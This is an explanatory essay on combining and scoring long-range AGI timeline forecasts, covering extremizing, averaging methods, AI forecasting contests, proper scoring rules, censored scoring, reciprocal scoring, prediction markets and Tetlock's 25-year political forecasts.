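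Using 50 percent as the neutral point causes another problem when forecasters start from a different base rate. Suppose the three forecasters all started from 10 percent and then adjusted for what each of them knew. Their geometric mean of 16 percent is above 10, so on balance their evidence favors a higher probability, and extremizing should raise the figure. With the same power of 1.5, extremizing raises it to 21 percent when measured from 10 percent, but lowers it to 8 percent when measured from 50. If a milestone has no settled base rate, extremizing could therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction.

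### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Two common ways to combine timeline forecasts are to average the probabilities people give for each deadline and to average the dates at which their forecasts reach a given probability. The second method could, for example, take the mean of the years in which each person's forecast reaches 50 percent, then do the same for 10 percent, 90 percent and so on.

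The choice matters most when forecasters fall into camps. For example, two camps of equal size might have bell-shaped forecasts. The early camp's forecast centres on 2030, with an 80 percent chance of arrival between 2027 and 2033. The late camp's forecast centres on 2060, with an 80 percent chance between 2050 and 2070.

| Chance of AGI by | Early camp | Late camp | Average of probabilities | Average of dates |
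|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | under 1% | 25% | under 1% |
| 2040 | over 99% | under 1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2050 | over 99% | 10% | 55% | 84% |
| 2060 | over 99% | 50% | 75% | over 99% |

Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks, one around 2030 and a lower, wider one around 2060. Averaging dates gives a single peak in 2045 and a 68 percent chance for the 2040s. The early camp gives that decade almost no chance, and the late camp about 10 percent. A government that planned for 2045 would be relying on a date neither camp thought likely, and would be fifteen years late if the early camp was right.

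Averaging dates is more sensible when forecasters use the same method and their measurements differ slightly. If two forecasters centre on 2029 and 2031 because they read the same trend a little differently, 2030 is a good compromise. Dates can't always be averaged if anyone thinks AGI may never arrive. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance that it never will has no date by which they consider its arrival 90 percent likely, so the group's 90 percent dates can't be averaged.

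Averaging probabilities has a weakness too, because it can make the median very unstable. In the example above, the combined forecast reaches 50 percent in 2034 if the early camp makes up 52 percent of the forecasters, but not until 2046 if it makes up 48 percent. A group's median date could therefore move by twelve years between two surveys because a few people from one camp didn't reply. Publishing the whole curve would show that the combined forecast had hardly changed.

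LEAP's method of pooling forecasts is closer to averaging probabilities than to averaging percentiles. Murphy and colleagues combine each expert's own range with the disagreement between experts, and describe the result as the full distribution of outcomes that the average expert predicts. This distribution widens when experts disagree, whereas averaging their answers percentile by percentile would hide much of the disagreement.

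Most of the figures people quote from LEAP are medians, which do not show how much the experts disagreed. For example, the median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30.

LEAP uses means for its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios because each person's three answers add up to 100 percent, and the medians might not. If three people answer 60/30/10, 10/70/20 and 20/20/60, the medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to only 70. The means are 30, 40 and 30, which add up to 100.

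### Who is in the crowd

Changing who takes part can move a combined forecast more than changing the formula. Suppose 60 members of a panel of 100 give AGI by 2035 a 10 percent chance and the other 40 give it 50 percent. The mean is 26 percent and the median is 10 percent. If the organisers replace eleven of the 60 with people who say 50 percent, the mean rises to about 30 percent and the median to 50 percent.

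Choosing forecasters with good track records doesn't resolve much of the disagreement about AI dates. The Metaculus community and LEAP's superforecasters both have strong records on short-term questions, but their median dates for AGI are more than fifteen years apart. Part of that gap may come from their different definitions. In the AI Digest survey, everyone answered the same questions, yet selecting the most accurate forecasters could still have picked people who expected early dates or people who expected late ones.

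Forecasters' professions seem to make little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so adding another fifty economists would probably not change LEAP's results much. How the organisers recruit people may matter more. LEAP sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and most of them reject the AI companies' forecasts of human-level AI by 2026 to 2029. The AI Digest survey mostly attracted AI Digest's own followers, many of whom had much earlier timelines.

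An organiser can at least decide how to weight the groups before seeing their forecasts, and then publish each group's forecast separately. Readers can then apply different weights if they trust one group more.

### What discussion adds

In the tournaments on world politics, teams did better than people working alone. Teammates could share news stories that others had missed and correct misreadings of the resolution criteria. But discussion also makes people's errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging their forecasts.

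If the members of a twelve-person team each have a typical error of 20 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives their average a typical error of about 10 points. Discussion might then cut each person's error to 12 points but also lead everyone to the same view of the main argument, raising the correlation to 0.9. The error of the average would rise slightly, to about 11 points, even though every member had become more accurate. If discussion had cut each person's error to 10 points, with the same rise in correlation, the average would have improved a little.

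Discussion is most useful when people have different facts to share and when outcomes soon show whether the group was wrong. But the members of a team forecasting AGI have mostly read the same reports, and a persuasive colleague's mistaken growth rate may go uncorrected for years. When Kokotajlo moved his doubling time towards his colleagues' slower estimates, he may well have improved his forecast, but he also made it less independent of theirs. A team can keep a record of independent forecasts by having everyone write one down before the discussion. If the discussion moves everyone in the same direction, the team can check whether a new fact or one person's confidence was responsible.

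### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to be worth including in a combined forecast. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot in a contest with a few dozen questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares results like these to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

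The main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, but the institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

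Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the comparison was unfair. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the leading systems may be mostly copying market prices.

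Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested that possibility by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the prices. On the market questions, 442 of the sets were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 50, copying the price would score 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

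This weakens the claim that Cassi copied the market price, because a system that only did that could outscore the market only by luck. It also shows that the superforecasters' advantage over the market was small. They had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent was "about right".

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is unfair to the AI, since it compares a single AI's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The crowd's forecast already benefits from averaging. That matters less for Cassi, whose system combines the forecasts of several models.

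Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. Each season, ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records, answer new questions and have three days for each one. They can read and discuss each other's forecasts, but the AI systems, or bots, can't see them. Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. To calculate the score, it divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the Pros' probability, takes the natural logarithm of the result and multiplies by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better.

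In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

The best AI systems and the best people are about equally accurate on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence for this than ForecastBench, because its human forecasts are recent and the Pros could work as a team. Neither contest tests forecasts of events ten years away.

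### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

An AI forecast costs a few dollars, so anyone can collect many of them to combine. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two companies' systems whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. One system gave a 7 percent chance, the other gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 percent. This agreement is reassuring if the three forecasts were independent. But the two systems could agree because they make the same mistake, if they run similar language models and search the same web pages.

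Two findings suggest a lot of overlap. Metaculus surveyed the bot builders after the spring contest. Excluding Metaculus's own bots, the ten highest-placed respondents all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Dominus found that 77 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. Averaging several of those with the market price would mostly count the market price again.

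Adding more bots also soon stopped helping. In the spring contest, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent, most would have cancelled out in such a large group. Instead, their errors seem to fall in the same direction often enough to shift the median.

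Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap. The builder of the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring added xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models. Asking one model to play several people seems less promising. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have considered telling an AI to answer as if it expected rapid AI progress. They say the AI raises its figures on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

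People and AI systems can also share errors. Astral Codex Ten says that the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In its example, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such miss would prove little, but misses in the same direction year after year suggest a shared mistake. Different groups of people have also erred together in predicting AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. AI systems had matched that score by July 2026, so an average of the three groups' predictions would probably have been several years too late.

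A forecaster who adds AI systems to a panel on AGI should weight them by how much independent evidence they provide. Suppose twenty people give an average of 40 percent for AGI by 2035, and eighty bots built on the same model all give 10 percent. The mean is 16 percent if every person and bot gets one vote, but 39 percent if the bots share a single vote.

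## Scoring a forecast whose outcome may be decades away

An organiser needs to know how accurate each forecaster is before giving some more weight than others. A question about AGI may not resolve for decades, but a good scoring rule lets the organiser learn a little about each forecaster's accuracy from every year that passes without AGI.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster can always minimise her expected penalty by stating what she believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. In 1956 John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, clearly stated the general condition for a score to be proper.

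The Brier score meets this condition. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected penalty is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, and the squared gap before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she expects the lowest penalty when she states what she believes. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the rule would reward her for stating something else. Someone who believed the probability was 30 percent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying zero.

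### Two percent or ten percent

The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two scores differ most for small probabilities, as the table shows for forecasts of 2 and 10 percent.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
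| 10% | 0.810 | 0.0100 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2 percent chance gets a Brier penalty 19 percent larger than one who gave it 10 percent, but a log penalty 70 percent larger.

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of its difference from the right one, so saying 2 percent when the right figure is 10 is penalized as much as saying 42 when the right figure is 50. The log score penalizes the first mistake about six and a half times as much as the second. That seems closer to how much the mistakes matter, since the first forecaster has understated the risk by a factor of five.

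Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scores for rare disasters for this reason. Someone who gives no chance to an event that then happens gets an infinite log penalty, which no later success can offset. The worst Brier penalty is 1, and a forecaster can recover from it. Metaculus also prefers log scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

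Some people would penalize forecasters more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it. For AI, that might mean a larger penalty for predicting a milestone too late than too early. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They suggest collecting honest probabilities and then letting policymakers decide which mistake they fear more.

### Scoring a whole range of dates

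To score a timeline forecast, an organiser can calculate a Brier score for each deadline and add them up. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With one deadline at the end of each year, it is

CRPS = sum over all deadlines of (probability of arrival by then − outcome by then)²

For each year-end deadline, the outcome is 1 if the milestone has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2029, 50 percent by 2030, 75 percent by 2031 and 100 percent by 2032. If the milestone arrives in 2031, her penalty is the sum of the squared errors, 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.375. Someone certain of 2030 would get 1, and someone certain of 2021 would get 10, because a forecast that names a single year is penalized one point for each year it is off.

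The log score for dates uses only the probability given to the year in which the milestone arrived, so it doesn't matter whether the rest of the forecast was concentrated one year away or thirty. The CRPS gives credit for near misses, which makes it attractive for dates because a forecast that is off by one year is usually almost as useful as a perfect one.

### Scoring before the event has happened

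An organiser who wants to score AI forecasts in 2030 will find that some milestones have arrived and many haven't. Scoring the first group and waiting for the rest favours people who expect everything early. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated products that break down at different times. Two forecasters had the same good information, but Hannah used it correctly while Penny expected breakdowns too soon. After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. On those products alone, Penny scored better than Hannah, with an average CRPS of 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better).

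The solution is to fix a cut-off date in advance and add up the Brier scores for every deadline before it, whether or not the milestone has arrived. If it hasn't arrived by the cut-off, all the outcomes are zero and the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities. With a cut-off at six months, Hannah scored 0.23 and Penny 0.28.

The log score needs a similar change. If the milestone arrives before the cut-off, the forecaster's score depends on the probability she gave to the year it arrived. Otherwise it depends on the probability she gave to the milestone not arriving by the cut-off. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes treating any outcome outside a question's range of dates or numbers the same way. Because these rules use only the forecast up to the cut-off, they also work for someone who thinks AGI may never arrive.

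If the cut-off applied only to milestones that haven't arrived, and the others were scored with the full CRPS, deadlines after the cut-off would count only when the milestone had already arrived. The right answer for those deadlines would always be 100 percent, so a forecaster could lower her expected penalty by pretending to be sure that the milestone would arrive soon after the cut-off. Taggart and colleagues tested a published score with this flaw, and it also ranked Penny first.

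They also prove that no scoring rule with a cut-off can reward honest forecasts of the average date, because the average depends on how late the latest dates are, and the cut-off hides this. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem, so an organiser should ask for those instead.

### How little one milestone can teach

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already arrived, and forecaster B gives it 3 percent. A's median falls in the fourth year and B's in the 23rd. The table shows the probability each forecaster gave to two possible results.

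| Result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival in five years | 0.8⁵ = 33% | 0.97⁵ = 86% | 2.6 to 1 for B |
| Arrival in the fifth year | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 8.2% | 0.97⁴ × 0.03 = 2.7% | 3.1 to 1 for A |

An observer who started undecided between A and B would be 72 percent confident in B after five years without the event, or 76 percent confident in A if the event arrived in the fifth year. Five years of waiting would therefore leave considerable doubt, even though A and B disagree by almost two decades. The evidence would favour B by 20 to 1 only after 16 years without the event.

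The ratio in the table matches the difference between the two log scores, but the CRPS can give a different winner. If the milestone arrives in the fifth year and the cut-off is at the end of that year, A's penalty is 0.86 and B's is 0.76, because A was too high at four deadlines in a row and B was badly wrong at only one. If the cut-off is one year later, A's penalty is 0.93 and B's is 1.46. The choice of cut-off matters less over thousands of forecasts, but someone who scores a single milestone with the CRPS should check whether a slightly different cut-off would change the result.

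More questions add less evidence when their outcomes are linked, and AI milestones are far from independent. One strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in a week, and a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could delay all the milestones. If A and B each repeated their forecast for five independent milestones and none arrived in five years, the evidence would favour B by more than 120 to 1. If the five were bound to arrive together, the ratio would be 2.6 to 1, the same as for one milestone.

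Extra questions add less evidence about a forecaster's skill when their results are correlated, just as averaging more forecasters helps less when their errors are correlated. Twenty questions whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide roughly as much evidence as two independent ones. A forecaster who got 18 of 20 AI questions right in one year may have made only one good guess, about how fast AI would progress that year. Scores from several years, or on subjects with different causes, such as regulation and chip production, would be better evidence of skill.

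### Scoring earlier questions

Old forecasts can't make up for the shortage of results. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most were too vague to judge, lacked probabilities, or offered no simple baseline for comparison. For example, a 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Many of the forecasting projects also had no plan for checking their forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

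As one substitute, Karger and colleagues suggest scoring people on indicator questions from question clusters or conditional trees. This assumes that people who are good at predicting the indicators are also good at judging what they imply about the milestone. Two forecasters could both give a 30 percent chance that AI agents will complete month-long software projects by 2028, and get identical scores. If the answer is yes, one might raise her chance of AGI by 2035 to 60 percent and the other to only 25. Their scores on the 2028 question can't show which of them is right about AGI.

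### Scoring predictions of later forecasts

An organiser could also ask people today what a panel will say in 2030 about the chance of AGI by 2045, then score their answers against the panel's forecast in 2030. The panel will have seen four more years of evidence, so its forecast should be closer to the truth.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the panel will say 70 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will say 20 percent. If the penalty is the squared error, her best prediction is the average, 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20, or 35 percent. If she trusts the panel to be well calibrated in 2030, 35 percent should also be her own probability today.

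Scoring forecasters on how well they predict a panel's later forecast fails if the panel follows fashion rather than evidence. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved 20 months earlier in little more than a year. Anyone who had predicted that move would have earned an excellent score, but we still don't know whether the new date is more accurate than the old one.

The way a forecast changes over time can show whether the forecaster overreacts to news, even if the outcome is never known. Karger and colleagues propose checking long-range forecasts for excess volatility, using a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to the fall in *p* × (1 − *p*), a measure of her uncertainty. Suppose she moves from 30 percent to 50, back to 30, up to 50 and back to 30 again. Her squared changes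 add up to 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such path could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would suggest that she overreacts. The test can't catch a forecaster who settles on the wrong number and never changes it.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that gives feedback within days. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might lead to honest answers: if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose.

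Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can agree without doing any research. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if all their answers match. They could all say zero, or all give the first figure they find online, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if one of them will always do the research properly, and the other two know that somebody will, those two can win only by doing the research too.

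To test the method, they asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 ten questions that would resolve on 30 June, such as the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and a second for coming close to the answers of 17 superforecasters. A control group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative number is better.

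| Group | Error of the best guesses | Error of the full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters scored on predicting the superforecasters' answers gave best guesses as good as those of forecasters scored on predicting the outcome. Their full ranges were slightly worse, but still better than those of forecasters who weren't scored. The two scored groups spent about the same time on the questions.

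This is encouraging, but it tests an easier version of the method. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that ordinary participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters instead of a group like their own. They may well have assumed the superforecasters' answers would be close to the truth. The superforecasters could also win prizes for matching the outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate. On an AGI question, neither group would have had that incentive.

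A second study used the method as its creators intended. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many deaths each of 13 policies or policy combinations would prevent. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

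### Bets and markets

Betting on a date gives people a reason to be accurate, but a distant payout weakens it. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI exists by then. If money in the bank earns 5 percent a year, a trader who gives AGI a 50 percent chance should pay no more than 0.5 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or 31 cents. A reader who treats that price as a probability will mistake a 50 percent forecast for a 31 percent one.

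A market can pay interest on the stakes to compensate traders for tying up their money, but they still have better uses for their time and money. If a contract costs 50 cents and should cost 60, the expected profit is 20 percent. That is excellent for a question that resolves next month, but over ten years it comes to about 1.8 percent a year. Mispriced long-term contracts may therefore stay mispriced. *Scoring Rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that ranking people by profit discourages them from forecasting long-term questions. Lending them money to cover the wait makes the rankings depend heavily on the return on the loan.

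Karger and colleagues prefer to ask forecasters for probabilities and combine the answers, partly because this has tended to beat prediction markets on questions that stay open for months or years.

AGI creates a further difficulty if it changes what money is worth. A catastrophe may leave nobody to collect, and an economic boom may make winners so rich that another thousand dollars hardly matters. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50 percent chance but thinks a dollar will be worth only a fifth as much to her if it arrives. Even with interest on the stakes, she will value a "yes" contract at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and a "no" contract at 0.5, so she will buy "yes" only below 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 cents. Lehmann describes the extreme case, in which an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy is paid only if the firm survives, so her best answer is always zero.

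Two people can avoid part of the problem if the doubter pays first. Suppose the doubter gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and the believer gives it 50 percent. The doubter pays the believer $100 today, and the believer agrees to repay the doubter with a larger sum in ten years if AGI hasn't arrived. At 5 percent annual interest, both expect to gain from any repayment between $181 and $326. The believer can spend the money before AGI arrives, but the doubter has to trust the believer to repay it ten years later.

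Another way to avoid the wait is to pay traders before anyone knows the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which traders arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each trader, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, and earlier traders earn money if they moved the forecast towards it. The last few traders get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives between their forecasts and the final one.

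Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior and have independent evidence. People who forecast AGI start from very different priors and read many of the same reports, so they meet neither condition.

### Does this reward agreement instead of truth?

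Reciprocal scoring, self-resolving markets and predictions of later forecasts all pay people for matching someone else's opinion. If that opinion is wrong, a forecaster who knows better loses money by saying so. In the model behind reciprocal scoring, each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the other group. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 40 percent chance, expects the other group to say 20 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best answer is then (40 + 3 × 20) ÷ 4, or 25 percent. The model avoids this distortion by assuming that everyone's information is correct on average.

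Karger and colleagues reply that the organiser should choose forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has a reason to expect the other group to be biased. They admit that someone with private information might withhold it, but argue that large groups solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. This argument works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for what an AI company employee has learned from seeing an unreleased model, because everyone on the other team would miss it.

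In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. They call such scores a silver standard and would trust them only if the scores make forecasts less noisy or less biased, or help predict events that do resolve. They propose pairing every long-range question with a prediction of the other team's answer, then checking over several years how well those predictions anticipate later forecasts and outcomes.

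This is a reasonable argument for using the method to make people work harder, since distant questions often go unscored otherwise, and the unscored group did worst in the 2021 experiment. It gives less support to the resulting date, because forecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within months, and many of them may share the same mistake about AI.

Paying for agreement can make answers less honest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. In one experiment, players who earned money for matching each other soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while players paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, so the result may not apply to difficult forecasts.

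If the Forecasting Research Institute split its superforecasters into two teams and asked each to predict the other's median year for AGI, they could agree without cheating by all answering 2047, the figure the institute has already published. Their agreement would then be no evidence that AGI will arrive in 2047. Requiring written reasons, as Karger and colleagues recommend, would make it easier to spot forecasters who had done no new work.

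## Quantities that change slowly

Paying forecasters to agree with each other avoids the wait for the outcome. Researchers in one study did wait, and scored forecasts up to 25 years after people made them. The forecasts concerned variables that change seldom or gradually, such as a country's borders. Borders stay the same in most years, so a forecast of no change is usually right, and it can take decades to find out whether someone who predicts a change knows anything that others don't.

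### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the outcomes of forecasts that Tetlock collected as a small addition to his earlier study of political experts. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that it had nuclear weapons. A declaration counted only if at least one test explosion backed it up. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away.

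Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on it. Nine counted as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country.

The researchers left out countries like Iceland. Including them would have pushed the base rate towards zero. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12 percent) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23 percent). The five nuclear cases involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years. India and Pakistan also tested their weapons one after the other in 1998, so the five cases were hardly independent.

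The probability scale was too coarse for such rare events. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and had to answer zero if they thought the chance was below 5 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero. Someone who gave a country a 4 percent chance in five years had to give the same answer as someone who thought the event impossible.

The table gives average Brier scores, from 0 (perfect) to 1. The "base rate" column shows the score for assigning every question a probability equal to the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

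| Questions | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

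Across all three periods, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. The experts gave an average 25-year probability of 72 percent to countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. When the experts gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

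### How accuracy fell with distance

The penalties rise as forecasts look further ahead, but they could do so without any loss of skill, because more countries change over 25 years and a mixture of changes and non-changes is harder to predict than a list where almost nothing happens. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate helps to correct for this. On borders, they beat it by about a third at five years but by only about an eighth at 25. The proliferation experts still beat it by half at 25 years.

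In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and his coauthors measure discrimination in a way that doesn't depend on how common the events are. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so guessing gets 50 percent. Proliferation experts fell only from 98 percent on five-year forecasts to 97 on 25-year forecasts, and non-experts from 93 to 89. On borders, accuracy fell from 86 to 75.

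These figures are evidence against the idea that expert forecasts are worthless after five years. That idea usually comes from Tetlock's earlier study, but Open Philanthropy points out that the study found a smaller decline in accuracy than people tend to assume.

The best way to combine the forecasts also depended on how far ahead they looked. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average with a more elaborate method that starts from the base rate, considers how far each person departed from it, and estimates how much separate information people hold. The elaborate method did best at 5 and 10 years, and the plain average did slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that experts know different useful things about the next decade, whereas their disagreements about a date 25 years away are mostly random error, which averaging removes. However, the elaborate method had an advantage because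 the researchers gave it the base rates that later turned out to be right. A forecaster combining opinions about AGI would have no base rate known to be right.

### Neglect of the time span

People often raise their probability estimates too little as the forecast period gets longer. Someone might put the chance of an event at 50 percent within five years and 60 percent within 25 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance within 25 years is actually 97 percent. Psychologists explain this as anchoring, in which people adjust too little from their first figure. People may also be judging something that has no time span, such as how aggressive a government is.

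The rule can also show when someone raises a forecast too much for longer horizons. In one of the study's worked examples, a forecaster gives probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 percent for 5, 10 and 25 years. Compounding the first figure gives 20, 36 and 67 percent, so the later answers are too high by 14 and 13 points. Adding 20 points every five years instead gives 20, 40 and 100 percent, which is slightly further from the forecaster's answers.

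Across all the real forecasts, the compounding rule differed from people's answers by 8 points on average, and addition differed by 10. Most people who began at 10 percent or more ended up below the compounded figure, and the proliferation experts came closest to it. The coarse answer scale makes this test less reliable. A forecaster who thought an event had a 4 percent chance of happening within five years, and compounded correctly, would reach 18 percent for 25 years. On the scale, those answers would be recorded as 0 and 20 percent, which would look like a mistake.

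The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers with what each group's 10-year figure implies if the risk stays constant.

| Period | Experts | Experts, compounded | Non-experts | Non-experts, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
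| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

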